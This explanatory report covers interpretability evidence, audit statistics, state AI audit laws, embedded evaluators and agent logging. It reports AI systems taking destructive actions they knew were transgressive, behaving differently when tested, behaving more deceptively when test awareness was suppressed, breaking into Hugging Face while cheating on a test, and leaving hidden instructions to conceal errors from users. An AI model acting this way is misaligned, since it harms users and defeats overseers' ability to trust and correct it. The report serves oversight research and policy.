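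Anthropic says all its recent system cards contain interpretability evidence, which would include the card for Claude Opus 5.5. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and circuit-tracing graphs as practical tools.

One use of interpretability is to explain behaviour that the developer has already seen. Behavioural tests had revealed that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware while taking these actions that they were transgressive. This suggested that the model was not simply ignorant of the rules. If so, teaching it the rules again would probably not help.

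Another use is to find out whether a model recognises tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. In an Anthropic test that gives a model an opportunity to commit blackmail, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the Anthropic autoencoder's description of its activations included that suspicion. The method found signs of suspicion in tests even when the model almost never voiced it, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. This difference makes it less likely that the autoencoder's descriptions mention suspicion whatever the input. If the descriptions are right, good behaviour in the blackmail test is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real use than it appears.

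Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the model then behaved more deceptively. An intervention like this is better evidence than a description, though suppressing one pattern may disturb others. Anthropic considered the result moderately concerning and released the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded in July that the model had no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic did not attribute a delay or a change in the release to internal evidence in any of these cases. This evidence may have influenced training or the release decision in ways that outsiders cannot see, but its visible effect has been on how confidently Anthropic describes its models.

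Even that effect depends on evidence that is hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in system cards, these tools are mainly applied to questions whose answers nobody knows, and that Anthropic usually hedges its claims about the results.

### What a clean scan proves

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious hidden fault. It scans the model and finds nothing. If the scan never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance of a fault is

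P(fault | clean scan) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

where *p* is the chance before the scan and *d* is the share of faults that the scan detects.

If 100 of 1,000 such models are faulty, a scan that detects half of all faults flags 50 models and passes 950, of which 50 are faulty. A model that passes then has a 5.3% chance of being faulty (50 in 950), roughly half the original 10%. A scan that detects 95% of faults passes 905 models, of which 5 are faulty, so the chance falls to 0.55%, about one-eighteenth of the original.

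The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who started at 1% would be at 0.5% after the weaker scan, slightly below the developer's estimate after the stronger one. Two people who agree completely about a scan can therefore still disagree about whether to release the model.

False alarms make both clean and flagged results less informative. If the weaker scan also flags 20% of sound models, a model that passes still has a 6.5% chance of being faulty, and only 22% of flagged models are faulty. After investigating repeated false alarms, a company may start to ignore the scan's warnings. AuditBench did not measure this problem, because the investigator always named ten behaviours and was not penalised for wrong ones.

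The arithmetic also supports Nanda's case for several layers. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault before testing, passing a scan that detects half of all faults lowers that chance to 5.3%. Passing a second such scan lowers it to 2.7% if the two scans miss faults independently, but leaves it at 5.3% if they miss the same faults. A developer would do better to combine an internal tool with a behavioural test than to run two similar tools, as long as the tool and the test miss different faults.

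The hardest number to obtain is *d*, the share of faults a developer would detect. A developer that plants 20 faults and finds all of them can be 95% confident only that it would detect at least 86% of faults of that kind. To be equally confident of detecting at least 95%, it would have to plant 59 faults and find them all. It would also have to vary how it plants them, since 59 faults planted the same way might all share the same telltale sign.

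Even then, the result would apply only to planted faults. A natural fault may not involve an out-of-place concept that a tool could detect, and there is no fault-free copy of the model for comparison. If 10% of models have a natural fault, and a scan with no false alarms detects 95% of planted faults but only 10% of natural ones, a model that passes the scan still has a 9.1% chance of having a fault. The developer, relying on tests with planted faults, would estimate that chance at 0.55%.

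## Whether auditors would agree, and who could enforce

A developer may offer a regulator a circuit as evidence of how its model works. That evidence is worth little if another competent analyst, with the same model and tools, would report an incompatible explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often that would happen.

### Thousands of defensible analyses of one model

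Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a task well known to interpretability researchers. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find the circuit behind this ability, an analyst replaces the activity on some of the model's 32,491 internal connections, measures how much worse the model's answers get, and keeps the connections that matter most.

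Mahale varied seven of the choices that an analyst makes along the way:

- how to score each connection (seven methods)
- what to put in place of the original activity (seven)
- which altered sentences to take replacement activity from (four)
- how to measure the model's performance (four)
- how strict a cut-off to use (three)
- how to word the prompts (two)
- which sample of prompts to use (five)

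Each option came from published software, so a competent analyst could defend it. A program ran the combinations without human analysts. One scoring method crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit passed the cut-off in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 remained.

Another program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The main version placed the behaviour mostly in the model's early, middle or late layers and classed the circuit by size as sparse, moderate or distributed, giving nine possible statements.

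Mahale's "flip rate" is the chance that two combinations picked at random yield different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of combinations and nᵢ is the number that yield statement i. If five of ten analysts say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle", 14 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so the flip rate is 69%. Mahale calls the evidence "filable" at a tolerance of α if the most common statement covers at least 1 − α of the combinations. The loosest tolerance considered is 20%, which requires the statement to cover 80%. The ten analysts' evidence would fail because only half of them gave the most common answer.

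For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, covering 41.1% of cases, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. A provider and an inspector could therefore both follow published practice and still give contradictory accounts of the same model.

Even the 41.1% figure overstates meaningful agreement. Mahale's figures imply that 2,692 of the 3,107 circuits behind the most common statement had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and every circuit that large yielded the same statement. Random selections of that size also yield only one statement, because they include nearly every component. Agreement among these circuits is therefore little evidence of how the model does the task.

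Restricting the analysts' choices reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

| What Mahale compared | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|
| Full statements, all combinations | 73.2% |
| Full statements, same performance measure | 59.4% |
| Statements about layers only | 57.3% |
| Statements about layers only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

The tools do find something real, since 27.5% of pairs of same-size circuits produced different full statements, compared with 42.3% for random selections of connections.

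### Limits of the experiment

Mahale is the preprint's only author and tested one small model on one task. By August 2026, Mahale had planned to repeat the test on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so. Larger models have more components, which could reduce or increase the disagreement.

The percentages are also based on every combination being equally likely. If most analysts use the same default settings, they would agree more often in practice. One performance measure accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits rather than the planned 25%, because far more circuits failed on the other three.

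A more serious doubt is that the statements Mahale designed describe where a circuit is and how large it is, but not what it does. Two analysts might name different layers and still agree that the model looks for the name that appears only once, yet Mahale's program would count them as disagreeing. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% under different boundaries between small and large circuits, but those versions of the statements still described location and size. Orgad and colleagues complain that a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" is not specific enough to help a developer fix a fault, and it would probably not help an inspector much either.

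The experiment is a reason not to accept a single circuit as proof of how a model works, but it does not show that providers cannot comply with the AI Act. The Act does not require circuits, and a provider can describe a system's general logic without them.

### When more than one explanation fits

Analysts could disagree even if none of them made a mistake. Suppose a network has two parts that can each find the right name without the other. One analyst could report part A as the circuit and another could report part B, and both reports would pass the test of whether the part reproduces the behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation under the field's own criteria. LIME and SHAP can also disagree without a mistake in either.

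An inspector might accept either report if the two circuits did the same job. Mahale checked this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits matched on 60% of sentences, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance between circuits with similar accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Most of the circuits were therefore not interchangeable versions of one mechanism, so a provider could not dismiss a contradictory audit by saying that both accounts were right.

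### Whether a standard protocol would help

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared auditing guidelines in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Their main example is the explanation of how small networks learn algebraic operations, which researchers have corrected repeatedly. They want researchers to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a common platform, and to turn the lessons into guidelines. Auditors would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

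Lan and colleagues give some simple sample guidelines, such as running a method on a random model to see whether it still "finds" something, testing an explanation on new inputs, and intervening on the model rather than relying on correlations. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

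A protocol that fixed every setting would reduce the flip rate to zero, because everyone would run the same program on the same inputs. But the circuit they all found could be wrong. Fixed settings would still have some value, because a provider could no longer try thousands of combinations and file the most flattering result.

Regulators could also standardise the wrong thing. Most of the variation in circuit size came from what analysts substituted for the model's original activity and which sentences they took the substitute from. Yet standardising the replacement method lowered the flip rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with 14 for standardising the performance measure.

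Mahale proposes that the provider list all the defensible settings, cite a source for each, and report how many of them support its statement. Regulators would then not have to decide which settings are right. But vague statements would pass most easily. "The model uses many of its components" might hold under every setting while giving the inspector almost no information. A provider could also leave out settings that gave awkward results, so an inspector would need the right to add some. And if the most common statement covered exactly 80% of the settings, about a third of pairs of settings would still support different statements.

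A better protocol might test predictions based on an explanation. An inspector could ask two analysts to predict how suppressing certain components would change the model's answers to new sentences, then suppress those components and compare the predictions with the results. Even if the analysts proposed different circuits, the inspector could judge whose was more accurate.

### What an enforcer would need

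Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read its answers. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which developers often keep private for their most powerful models.

Even full access to a finished model may come too late for auditors to catch some problems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

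An enforcer also needs people who can use this access. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability methods require a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software, which people outside the field often lack. An inspector who lacks this expertise might accept the first circuit the software produced without trying other settings.

To protect trade secrets, auditors can work on the developer's premises and publish only their conclusions. But the public then has to trust them, and nobody else can repeat their analysis. Given Mahale's results, this is a problem for circuits, since a team working alone could easily have reached a different conclusion with other reasonable settings. An enforcer that wants to rely on circuits should give at least two teams access and have them work separately.

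The enforcer also needs a sanction it can apply in practice. To fine a provider for a false explanation, a regulator would have to prove that the explanation was false, and the provider could cite a published method in its defence. The regulator could much more easily penalise a provider for refusing access, failing to keep records or skipping a required test.

Authorities can also act on what a system did without explaining why. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

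### Audit laws in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

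Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to disclose how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report safety incidents. The main weakness of such laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), is that they rely on documents that developers write about themselves. Illinois adds an outside check, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as a notable difference from the other two laws.

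An auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with the state's AI safety act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, a large developer's safety framework must cover several areas, including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and outside evaluations. The developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. Neither this summary nor the law firms' accounts of the three laws mentions a requirement for interpretability evidence, so a developer could apparently pass the audit without anyone understanding its model.

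The audit might still cover interpretability indirectly. Developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them, so if a company promised in its framework to examine a model's internals before release, an auditor could presumably check that it did. A cautious company therefore has a reason not to make that promise.

A company might also release several models between annual audits. If it skipped a promised check on one of them, the auditor might not find out until months after people had started using that model.

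### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The pledges are voluntary, but they could give outsiders much of the access that interpretability work requires.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's other conditions as sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Anthropic began with the nonprofit METR, giving six of its staff company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories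 agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic's employees can talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague, but not about customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions can also cover certain architectural details. An interpretability finding such as a circuit is a claim about particular components of a model, so these redactions might prevent METR from publishing enough for anyone else to check it.

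Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a public authority that can take legal action, while METR's main power is to publish. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval to publish.

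Independence is also difficult to arrange. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, although Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

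On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well monitoring works |
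| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

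Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main task is interpretability. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the extra help, but a company that helps OpenAI debug its models is in a poor position to certify that OpenAI understands them.

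Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

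Under Apollo's publication terms, an outside check can be useful and still hard to verify, because readers may learn that evidence is missing without learning what it was. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess the conclusion. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

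Neither company's pledge makes interpretability evidence a condition of release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support deeper access for evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. A government that adopted such rules could make access compulsory, but would still have to decide what evaluators should look for.

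### What logs can replace

A regulator could require logs for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. A log can record the instructions an agent received, the information it read, each tool it used, and who approved its actions. An investigator can check a log much more easily than a circuit, by comparing its entries with independent records such as those of the email server.

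*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in such audit trails among the ways agents can fail. It also gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". A good log would record what the user asked for, which files the agent found, and whether anyone approved the deletion. That may be enough to restore the files and decide who was responsible.

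The log would not explain why the agent took "old" to refer to those files. It might include reasons that the agent wrote down, but Syed and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect its actual computation. The investigator could restore the original files and rerun the agent with a clearer instruction, such as "delete files that nobody has opened for two years". If the agent deleted active files in 14 of 20 runs with the original wording but in only one of 20 with the new wording, the original wording probably caused the deletions. To make this test possible, a rule would have to require the company to keep the exact version of the model as well as the log.

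Approvals need similar care, because a log can prove that an employee clicked "approve" but not that she understood what she was approving. The log may still show that she approved actions too quickly to have understood them, for example if she approved 300 in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each.

A log is also unreliable if the agent writes it. UA.News reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. The software that runs the tools should therefore record their use automatically, in a place the agent cannot edit.

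Logs are less useful for a system that only turns an application into a score. They can record the input and the result, and an inspector can rerun the model on altered applications, but there are no intermediate actions to examine. A log of actions also cannot reveal a harmful aim that an agent has not yet acted on. An auditor looking for such an aim would have to provoke the behaviour in tests or examine the model's internals.
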